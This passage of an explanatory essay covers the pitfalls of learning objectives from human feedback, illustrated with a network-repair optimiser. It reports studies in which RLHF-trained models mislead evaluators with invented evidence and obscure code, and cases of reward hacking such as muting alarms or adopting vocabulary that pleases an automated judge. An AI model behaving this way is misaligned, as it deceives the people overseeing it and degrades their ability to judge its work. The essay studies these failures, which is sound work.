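Here ρ is an upper bound on the error in the assumed beliefs, and Q depends on how well the true beliefs separate different objectives. If the true beliefs barely separate the objectives, Q can be very large, and even a small error could be serious. The result does not reduce any existing ambiguity.

A bigger practical obstacle is that operators do not assign probabilities to complete histories of a network. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead models beliefs about features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The learner can then treat approval as a sign that grasping is good, even when no grasp took place. The paper proves that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

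If the network's operators assume a typical amount of spare capacity whenever the screen does not show it, their belief about capacity never varies, so their choices contain no information about how much they value it. The company could fix this by showing the capacity chart in some cases. Lang and Forré allow for specially chosen situations like these. They also suggest using large pretrained models to represent what people believe, but their work is theoretical. Li and colleagues argue that belief models specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks, where an agent's actions and their effects can take almost any form.

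### Do trained models mislead real evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become worse at judging a language model after it is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. For one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. For the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Participants earned more money for correct judgments, and they did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

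The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model fitted either to general chat preferences or to people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
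|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. According to the figures in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, and it fell by 1.8 points with general chat preferences. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the result.

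The trained models' wrong answers had become harder to catch. Their arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, and evaluators could easily find its mistake.

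However, a later check casts doubt on what caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage. A model trained this way had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

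Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chat preferences, giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer setup but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the other two models. They also found truncated text in the programming task, but it affected only about a third of the problems.

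In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long document either. They add that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. Some workplaces do have these limits, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither limit.

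The study is therefore good evidence that people can become worse at catching a model's errors after the model is trained, but weak evidence that ordinary training usually has this effect. The follow-up supports the broader point about missing information, since accuracy improved greatly once the passage was available. But it gave the passage back to both the model and the reward model, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from a better-informed judge.

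### Approving without checking

Operators can also have the right information and not look at it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to approve a machine's proposal without checking it properly. An operator who never opens the capacity chart sees no more than one who does not have it, so the analysis above still applies. Trust also has the same effect as low suspicion in the CUDA example. The more readily operators assume that silence means nothing went wrong, the more a system gains by leaving out bad news.

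*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides indirect evidence that people can fail to notice what they are approving. Participants compared unfamiliar texts, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. No machine recommended an action in this task, so the result shows choice blindness rather than automation bias. It still suggests that a confirmation click can be poor evidence that someone has examined what they are confirming, which is another reason to be cautious about NPO's low override rate.

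Errors of this kind may also be hard to find in the data. When Wu deliberately corrupted labels, the reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of them were corrupted, yet the standard measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed. A company that monitored only that measure could miss the damage.

### The outage comes after the label

Operators cannot see consequences that have not happened yet. Suppose that removing a link in the afternoon saves repair time worth 2 points, but has a 10% chance of contributing to an outage next month, which would be a loss of 50 points. On average, the removal is worth 2 − 5 = −3. An operator who puts the chance of an outage at 1% will value the removal at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and approve it in good faith.

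The company could wait a month before recording the label, but even then 20 removals would have a 12% chance of causing no outage.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to give evaluators hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' full details. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the requirement. A language model also played the evaluator during training, but the researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people.

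| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome was known (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome was known (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with the maximum for the lowest price. On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse than if they had bought nothing. Yet people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly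 said that none did.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a shopping test. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths became more common.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight can help even if the simulation is imperfect. A chatbot that learns from immediate ratings can earn higher ratings by making the user too optimistic about a product. If the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, exaggeration no longer improves the forecast that the evaluator sees.

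The company could simulate the evening's traffic and a second link failure on the network, then show the operator the result before asking for a label. This would probably catch the problem with link 12. But a network simulation is harder to get right than a shopping simulation, which only has to reveal whether a television has 8K resolution, because it has to include the cause of next month's outage. If nobody thought to model that cause, the operator will see a reassuring result and approve the removal with more confidence than they would have had without the simulation.

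## What if the learner misreads what a label means?

Suppose the company fixes the screen so that the network's operators see spare capacity, failing neighbours and an accurate forecast for the next month. They check everything carefully and click on the plan they want. The learner can still infer the wrong objective, because it receives only the click and must use a preference model to work out what the operators meant by it.

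*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that knows only what she chose can't tell whether to cook vegetables more often or to look for healthier ice cream.

### Rewarding the preparation

Before a technician repairs a link, the optimiser has to drain it, which means moving its traffic elsewhere. Draining is a means to a repair and has a cost of its own, because it uses up spare capacity. Marklund and colleagues' formal example has three states, which fit this case well:

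| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Link healthy | 0 | With probability ε, a fault appears and the optimiser drains the link |
| Link drained | −1 | The optimiser has the link repaired, or leaves it drained |
| Link repaired | M | The link is healthy again |

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01, so a fault appears about once in 100 steps. If the optimiser has every drained link repaired immediately, the average reward is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or 0.97 per step. If it leaves the link drained forever, the average is −1, the lowest possible.

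A drained link has a low reward but a high value, which here means the future reward that the state leads to under the best policy. Its value is about 97 higher than a healthy link's, because a repair is only one step away. Marklund and colleagues describe a learner that confuses the two by the formula

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion. With β = 0.03, a drained link earns a learned reward of 1.94 at every step. Repairing links promptly earns only 1.00 per step on average, because a long wait for the next fault follows each repair. The optimiser therefore drains the link and never repairs it. In this example, any β above about 0.02 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, produces the worst policy once M is large enough and ε small enough.

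Standard methods can produce far more confusion than that. Suppose people judge a short clip by adding up its rewards and the value of its final state. The usual learner, from Christiano and colleagues, models people as counting only the rewards. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value plus a constant, which means β is 1. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

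Ng and colleagues' safe bonus, described earlier, also encourages progress, but it rewards changes in value, so a link that stayed drained would bring no further bonus.

Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment on Atari games that Marklund and colleagues discuss. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the trained program stayed there. It could do so indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

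The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards follow their formula exactly. They expect trouble where the goal is rewarding but rarely reachable and a promising intermediate state is easy to stay in, as is the case in the network. Engineers would notice a link that never came back and could patch the reward, but the optimiser might then settle on another stage of preparation.

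### Judging the decision or the result

People may also take into account how well the system acted from where it started. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two assumptions about what people judge. The usual one is partial return, the sum of the rewards in the clip. Their alternative is regret, the amount by which the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results,

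regret = value at the start − (partial return + value at the end)

Both models then use the Bradley–Terry curve to turn a difference into a probability. For example, suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away.

| | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
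| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the van that drives towards its destination, which seems much closer to what people would do. The models can also predict opposite preferences. If one car is speeding towards a wall and another has just escaped a crash with a scrape, the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first car, because that car has not hit anything yet.

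Knox and colleagues tested the models on online workers, who learned to drive a virtual van around a grid. The researchers told them the dollar value of every reward, such as 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving people's actual answers probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model predicted better than the others but still predicted individual answers poorly.

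The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model, which otherwise did worse than driving at random. They also had to patch that model, because adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions when two clips are equally long. The constant can still change how the van drives, since a van that earned 1 per step instead of losing 1 would avoid its destination for ever.

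*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret and the learner treats what it infers from their judgments as reward. If the learner recovers the regret of each action exactly, the mistake is harmless, because the best action always has zero regret and every other action has more. But Marklund and colleagues report that systems trained on an approximation of regret did poorly in several of the tasks tested.

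Network operators could easily judge decisions when the learner treats their labels as judgments of results. Suppose they compare two cases. In one, the optimiser recklessly took a link out of service in the afternoon, and nothing went wrong. In the other, it sensibly waited, and an unrelated fault caused an outage. Operators who prefer the sensible decision will choose the case with the outage, and the learner will wrongly infer that they don't mind outages much.

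### When operators want different things

The three extruder operators could each have their own setting, but all the network's operators share link 12. Suppose that 60% of them gain 1 if the optimiser uses plan A instead of plan B, and 40% lose 5. If everyone answers for themselves and nobody makes a mistake, A wins 60% of the labels, and the Bradley–Terry model puts its utility about 0.41 above B's. But the average effect of choosing A is

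0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The labels would be the same if the minority lost only 0.05, in which case A really would be better on average.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the learner's input, such as who the labeller is, what instructions they received or the day of the week. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but greatly harms the students who need the money.

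They prove that, with hidden context, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance that an option beats the others. This can make the ranking of two plans depend on a third. Suppose the engineers add plan C, a slightly worse version of B. The majority rank the plans A, B, C, and the minority rank them B, C, A. Plan A beats each rival 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. Plan B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70%. B now ranks first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

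In this case the extra plan produces the better result only because of which plans the engineers chose to compare. The extra plan also gives the majority a reason to lie, since A would win again if they all ranked B last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard method does recover this ranking when the hidden context acts like random noise that is similar for every option. Asking operators to put numbers on their gains and losses could reveal the average, but a 5 would have to mean the same to every operator, and those with extreme preferences could dominate the result.

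Their partial remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The data used to train the reward models did not record which criterion each labeller had used. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

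| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its range nearly halved the error rate of the standard combined model, with little loss of helpfulness. The estimated ranges also showed that something was missing from the data. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets of labels.

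A company can often do better by recording who gave each label and on which shift. It can then discover, for example, that 40% of operators consistently reject plan A, and ask them what they would lose under it. The company would still have to decide how much weight to give that loss, because the labels cannot determine this.

### One click, several reasons

An operator can reject a plan for several reasons, but the rejection looks the same each time. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) makes this argument about language models. A person may prefer an answer because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or just shorter. If the learner receives only the preference, it may learn what people like on average without learning what to do when truthfulness and politeness conflict.

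Suppose that last month the operators rejected every removal proposed in the afternoon, when spare capacity was always low. They might have objected to the hour or to the lack of capacity. Both explanations fit the labels, but on a quiet Sunday afternoon with plenty of capacity, the first would rule out a removal and the second would allow it. More labels from ordinary weekdays would not help. The engineers would need to ask the operators for their reasons, or ask them to label cases that separate the two explanations, such as an afternoon removal with plenty of spare capacity.

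The reason for a label may also be a rule that the operators would never trade away. Zhou and colleagues point out that a single score lets one consideration make up for another, so a fast enough repair could outweigh any loss of spare capacity. They accept that one score works when the goals are measurable and stable and people are willing to trade them off. They also warn against treating all disagreement between labellers as noise, since some of it may reflect expertise or a conflict of values.

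Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, but Siththaranjan and colleagues' results support part of it. A reward model trained on labels given for two different reasons was much worse at rejecting harmful answers than one trained on harmlessness alone. Zhou and colleagues propose that systems keep the objectives separate and work out which ones apply in each situation. This would help with reasons that somebody has already identified. But the original argument for learning from feedback was that operators can't list everything they want, so any list of reasons will probably be incomplete.

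### Choices that conflict with considered wishes

People also do things they would rather not do. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models someone who decides rationally whether to engage with a recommendation but then stays for a length of time determined by impulse. The algorithm's objective is to maximise the time they spend. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer.

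Suppose the singer holds their attention for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. If they always accept calm music, they have to accept the singer less than a third of the time before calm music becomes the better recommendation for the algorithm:

chance of accepting the singer × 30 < 10

Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. For anyone less patient, the algorithm's objective prevails. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, can greatly reduce how far ahead people need to look.

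The result is theoretical. It assumes that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, and the main analysis has only two kinds of item. But the same conflict could arise wherever a system learns from implicit feedback. For example, a network operator on the night shift may open every dramatic alert and spend twenty minutes on each, while wanting to see only faults that matter. If the optimiser treats time spent as interest, it will show the operator more dramatic alerts. A "show fewer of these" button would let the operator correct this without ignoring alerts that might be important.

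### How the question affects the answer

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested whether the screen on which people give feedback makes a difference. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it in 2026. Its 360 participants guided a program that either summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photos, and each participant used one of six screens:

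- a slider for rating one result
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a slider for each of several results
- a ranking of several results without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties, in which people could also show how far apart the results were

Every screen included an "I don't know" option. The program showed preset variations for the first four rounds and then used the feedback to choose what to try next. Participants could stop once they were satisfied, or continue for up to 20 rounds.

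People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than people who chose between two. In the summary task, people who could not declare a tie chose "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could. A learner that took "I don't know" to mean a lack of information would often have been wrong, since many people without a tie option probably thought the two summaries were equally good.

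Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking that shows distances. Their results clearly support this for photos, where it led to higher estimated utility than every other screen. For summaries, it did no better than the other two rankings, and the simple choice between two results had a higher estimated utility. The rating screens also used a different search algorithm from the others, which makes the comparison imperfect. And since nobody knew the participants' true preferences, we cannot tell from the study which screen measured them most accurately.

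### Could unlimited data settle what someone wants?

Each of these problems has its own partial remedy, such as a better preference model or a record of who gave each label. Collecting more data on behaviour wouldn't replace these remedies. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't work out both what people want and how they decide from behaviour alone.

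They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner observes the behaviour and has to find the pair that produced it, but many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. Here are four that could explain an operator's clicks:

| What the operator wants | How the operator decides |
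|---|---|
| Fast repairs with enough spare capacity | Usually well, but worse when rushed |
| Nothing | Clicks in this pattern regardless |
| To click in exactly this pattern | Perfectly |
| Slow repairs and no spare capacity | Usually chooses the opposite of what they want |

More clicks cannot rule any of these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

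Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't help. A program for the second or third explanation needs little more than a record of the behaviour. The fourth is almost exactly as complex as the first, because it only reverses the wants and the way of acting on them.

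The first explanation is probably more complex than the second and third because it has to describe the operator's biases in detail. For example, a realistic planner would have to include the fact that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language. They argue informally that the realistic one is more complex.

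Their poker example shows why this matters, because the same action could come from opposite wants. Only one unlikely hand would let Bob beat Alice, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand.

Most people would still guess that she wants the money, and Armstrong and Mindermann base their reply to their own result on this kind of guess. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient. The Bradley–Terry model already includes one, that people choose what they want more often than not,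 which rules out the operator who wants slow repairs. A company could reasonably add that its operators do not want outages, and that a judgment made with time to think counts for more than one made in a rush.

The result means that data can't replace assumptions about people, and a learner with a wrong assumption can become very confident in the wrong objective. It doesn't show that learning from feedback is hopeless, since nobody proposes to do it without such assumptions.

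Proofs that a learner can recover what people want also depend on such assumptions. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons can identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Their proof assumes that people judge by regret and that the learner knows they do. Judging by regret requires people to recognise the best behaviour when they see it. The proof also assumes that the data includes every possible pair of equally long clips, infinitely many times.

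If people judge by partial return, even that much data may not be enough. Suppose a safe plan earns 0, and a risky plan has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky plan is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares results without ever making a mistake will give the same answers in both cases, ranking a win above the safe plan and the safe plan above a loss. Occasional mistakes would help the learner, because people make more of them when the difference between results is small.

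Knox and colleagues could compare their two models directly because they had told people the true rewards. A company can't run the same test on its operators' real work because it is still trying to find out what the true rewards are.

### Fitting people to the model

Engineers can also try to make their assumption true by changing how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of doing this: giving people the information they need to apply a particular preference model, training them to follow the model, and rewording the question.

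Giving people the information requires knowing the true reward function, so the researchers present it only as a proof of concept. Changing the wording is much easier. It brought people's answers closer to the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

Training may suit network operators, who already have to learn to use the system. The company could teach them to judge either the decision, given what anyone knew at 14:10, or the state of the network the next day, and then use a learner built on the same assumption. It has to choose carefully, because if operators learn to count only what happens during a short clip, their labels may fit the standard model very well but omit their worry that another link will fail at 18:00.

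## What happens when a system optimises hard on imperfect labels?

An error in the learned objective does little harm while the system rarely produces the affected outcomes. Optimisation can make those outcomes common, because it selects for high scores and some outcomes score highly only because the learned objective overrates them.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid usually comes from someone whose estimate was too high, so the winner overpays. Similarly, if the network's optimiser considers 50 repair plans and picks the one with the highest score, it will tend to pick a plan whose score is too high. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that strong optimisation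 moves a system towards outcomes that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. A reward model that is accurate about ordinary plans can therefore be wrong about the ones the optimiser selects.

### A bad plan with the best score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes. The numbers below are Gans's, but the three network plans used to illustrate them are invented. Acceptability is the chance that a plan meets the operators' real requirements. The learned reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to a spurious feature that happened to please people when they gave their labels, such as a screen with no alarms.

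| Plan | Share of the starting system's proposals | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the maintenance window | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Pull the link at once | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Mute the alarm | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Muting the alarm has the highest learned reward and the lowest acceptability. Ordinary tests would hardly reveal this problem, because the starting system rarely proposes muting the alarm. Across that system's proposals, the learned reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability. It would correctly rank 92% of random pairs of different plans.

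Suppose the engineers train the system to maximise the objective used for InstructGPT, average reward − β × KL. As before, the best policy multiplies each plan's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results, so a smaller β means harder optimisation. Gans works out what happens as β approaches zero, and the same formula gives the rows in between.

| β | Mutes the alarm | Average learned reward | Average acceptability | KL |
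|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Acceptability improves at first, because the learned reward correctly ranks waiting above pulling the link. Once the system has almost stopped pulling links in the afternoon, it can only raise the learned reward further by muting more alarms. Acceptability then falls below where it started, entirely because of a gap of 0.02 between the two highest learned rewards. The learned reward increases with each row of the table, so a company that tracked only that number would see steady progress.

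### How far has the policy moved?

The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point:

KL = sum over plans of p(new) × ln(p(new) / p(start))

KL is the average logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each plan, weighted by how often the trained policy proposes that plan. If training hasn't changed any of the probabilities, KL is zero. If the original policy proposed muting the alarm 2% of the time and the trained policy always does, that plan has become 50 times more likely, so KL is ln 50, or about 3.9.

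Engineers often cap or penalise KL divergence, which gives the system an optimisation budget. Gans compares the penalty to an adjustment cost in economics, a penalty for departing from the status quo. In the example, a budget of about 0.6 would stop the system near its best point, but nobody could find that number without knowing the true acceptabilities.

A system can use the same KL budget without any training. In best-of-n sampling, it draws n plans from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which gives a KL of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the three plans above, the plan chosen from 4 draws has an average acceptability of 0.84. With 50 draws, 64% of the chosen plans mute the alarm, and average acceptability drops to 0.58.

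Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works out what a KL budget guarantees. Let M be the width of the range in which the proxy's errors lie. The average amount by which the proxy overrates the system's behaviour can then change by at most

M × √(KL / 2)

Errors in the three-plan example span 0.52, so a budget of 0.1 would limit the extra overrating to about 0.12. The budget limits only this overrating, and the system could still get worse within it.

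How much protection the budget gives depends on where the errors are. Wahi calculates what happens to a system with five possible outputs under two faulty scores. The first gives top marks to a bad output that the starting system produces 0.5% of the time, so a policy that always produced it would have a KL of ln 200, or 5.3. The second gives top marks to a worthless output that the starting system already produces half the time, so always producing it means a KL of only ln 2, or 0.7. Under the second score, best-of-n makes the results worse from the first extra sample.

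A KL budget is therefore much better at preventing rare exploits than common mistakes. If the network's starting system often takes links out of service in the afternoon, and operators approve because their screen doesn't show spare capacity, the optimiser can do this more often while diverging little from the starting system.

### How much do more labels help?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true performance rises and then falls under optimisation. Because nobody can observe the true objective, the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in its place. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so quadrupling the divergence roughly doubled the gain.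 Beyond some point, the score declined. The researchers also varied the number of labels but found no clean rule for its effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given request with probability p. The system learns from M comparisons and may move by a KL of at most K. They prove that its average gain over the starting policy, however it uses the comparisons, is at most

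σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. K matters because a policy that must stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best answers. M matters because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so at best the system can pick the winner among those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly with N, no faster than √(2 ln N).

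Suppose p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter. With 1,000 comparisons, the bound is 3.90σ. With 1,000,000, it is 5.39σ, about 38% higher. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion, would add only 21%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve gains of the same order. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

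They then tested the rule on language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true objective, or "gold" model, and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels, applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although ln M then fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln M). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

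The results also come from favourable conditions. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by consulting the gold model, which a company can't do. More importantly, all the labels came from the true scoring, with at most random noise, so the results don't cover labels with systematic omissions. If the network's screen leaves out spare capacity, a million labels will give a more precise estimate of how good plans look when spare capacity isn't shown.

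### Can a more accurate proxy do more damage?

Suppose a reward model scores repair plans from 0 to 1. It is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000 and gives a perfect score to the remaining one, which is worthless, so its average error is 0.001. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of encountering such a plan, and will choose it if no other plan has a perfect score. With 5,000 plans, the chance of encountering one is more than 99%.

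Suppose another reward model overrates every plan by 0.3. Its average error is 300 times as large, but it does no damage because it ranks the plans in the right order. Wahi uses a constant error like this to show that an imperfect proxy need not lead to any decline. He also warns that a judge can agree well with reference labels while making a kind of mistake that is too rare to affect the average but can still dominate what the optimised system does. This is possible because average error is measured on the outcomes that the starting system produces, and the optimised system produces different ones.

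True quality can also stay the same while the measured score rises. Wahi reports on a production system in which an optimiser rewrote a language model's instructions. The share of answers whose reasoning passed an automated judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new instructions adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Khalaf and colleagues set out to classify the possibilities for best-of-n and similar methods. As optimisation gets stronger, they conclude, true quality must follow one of four courses:

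- It rises throughout.
- It rises and then falls.
- It falls and then rises.
- It falls from the start.

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose we rank plans by their proxy score, and the bottom half are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are worthless and the top 0.1% are good. A single random plan is good 40% of the time. The highest-scoring of 3 random plans is good 61% of the time, the highest-scoring of 30 only 7%, and the highest-scoring of 5,000 more than 99%. Quality therefore rises, falls and rises again as the number of plans grows. The four courses do cover every case in which true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, which may well be the usual situation.

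Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models as proxies for true quality, using up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, true quality rose and then collapsed. In others, optimising the proxy lowered true quality throughout, so the initial policy was best. Their method for finding the best stopping point needs a sample of true scores and assumes that true quality has only one peak.

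For the network, this means the engineers can't conclude from a good accuracy figure or an early improvement that further optimisation is safe. They would have to examine the plans the optimised system selects and find out what happened after each one.

### Could hard optimisation be catastrophic?

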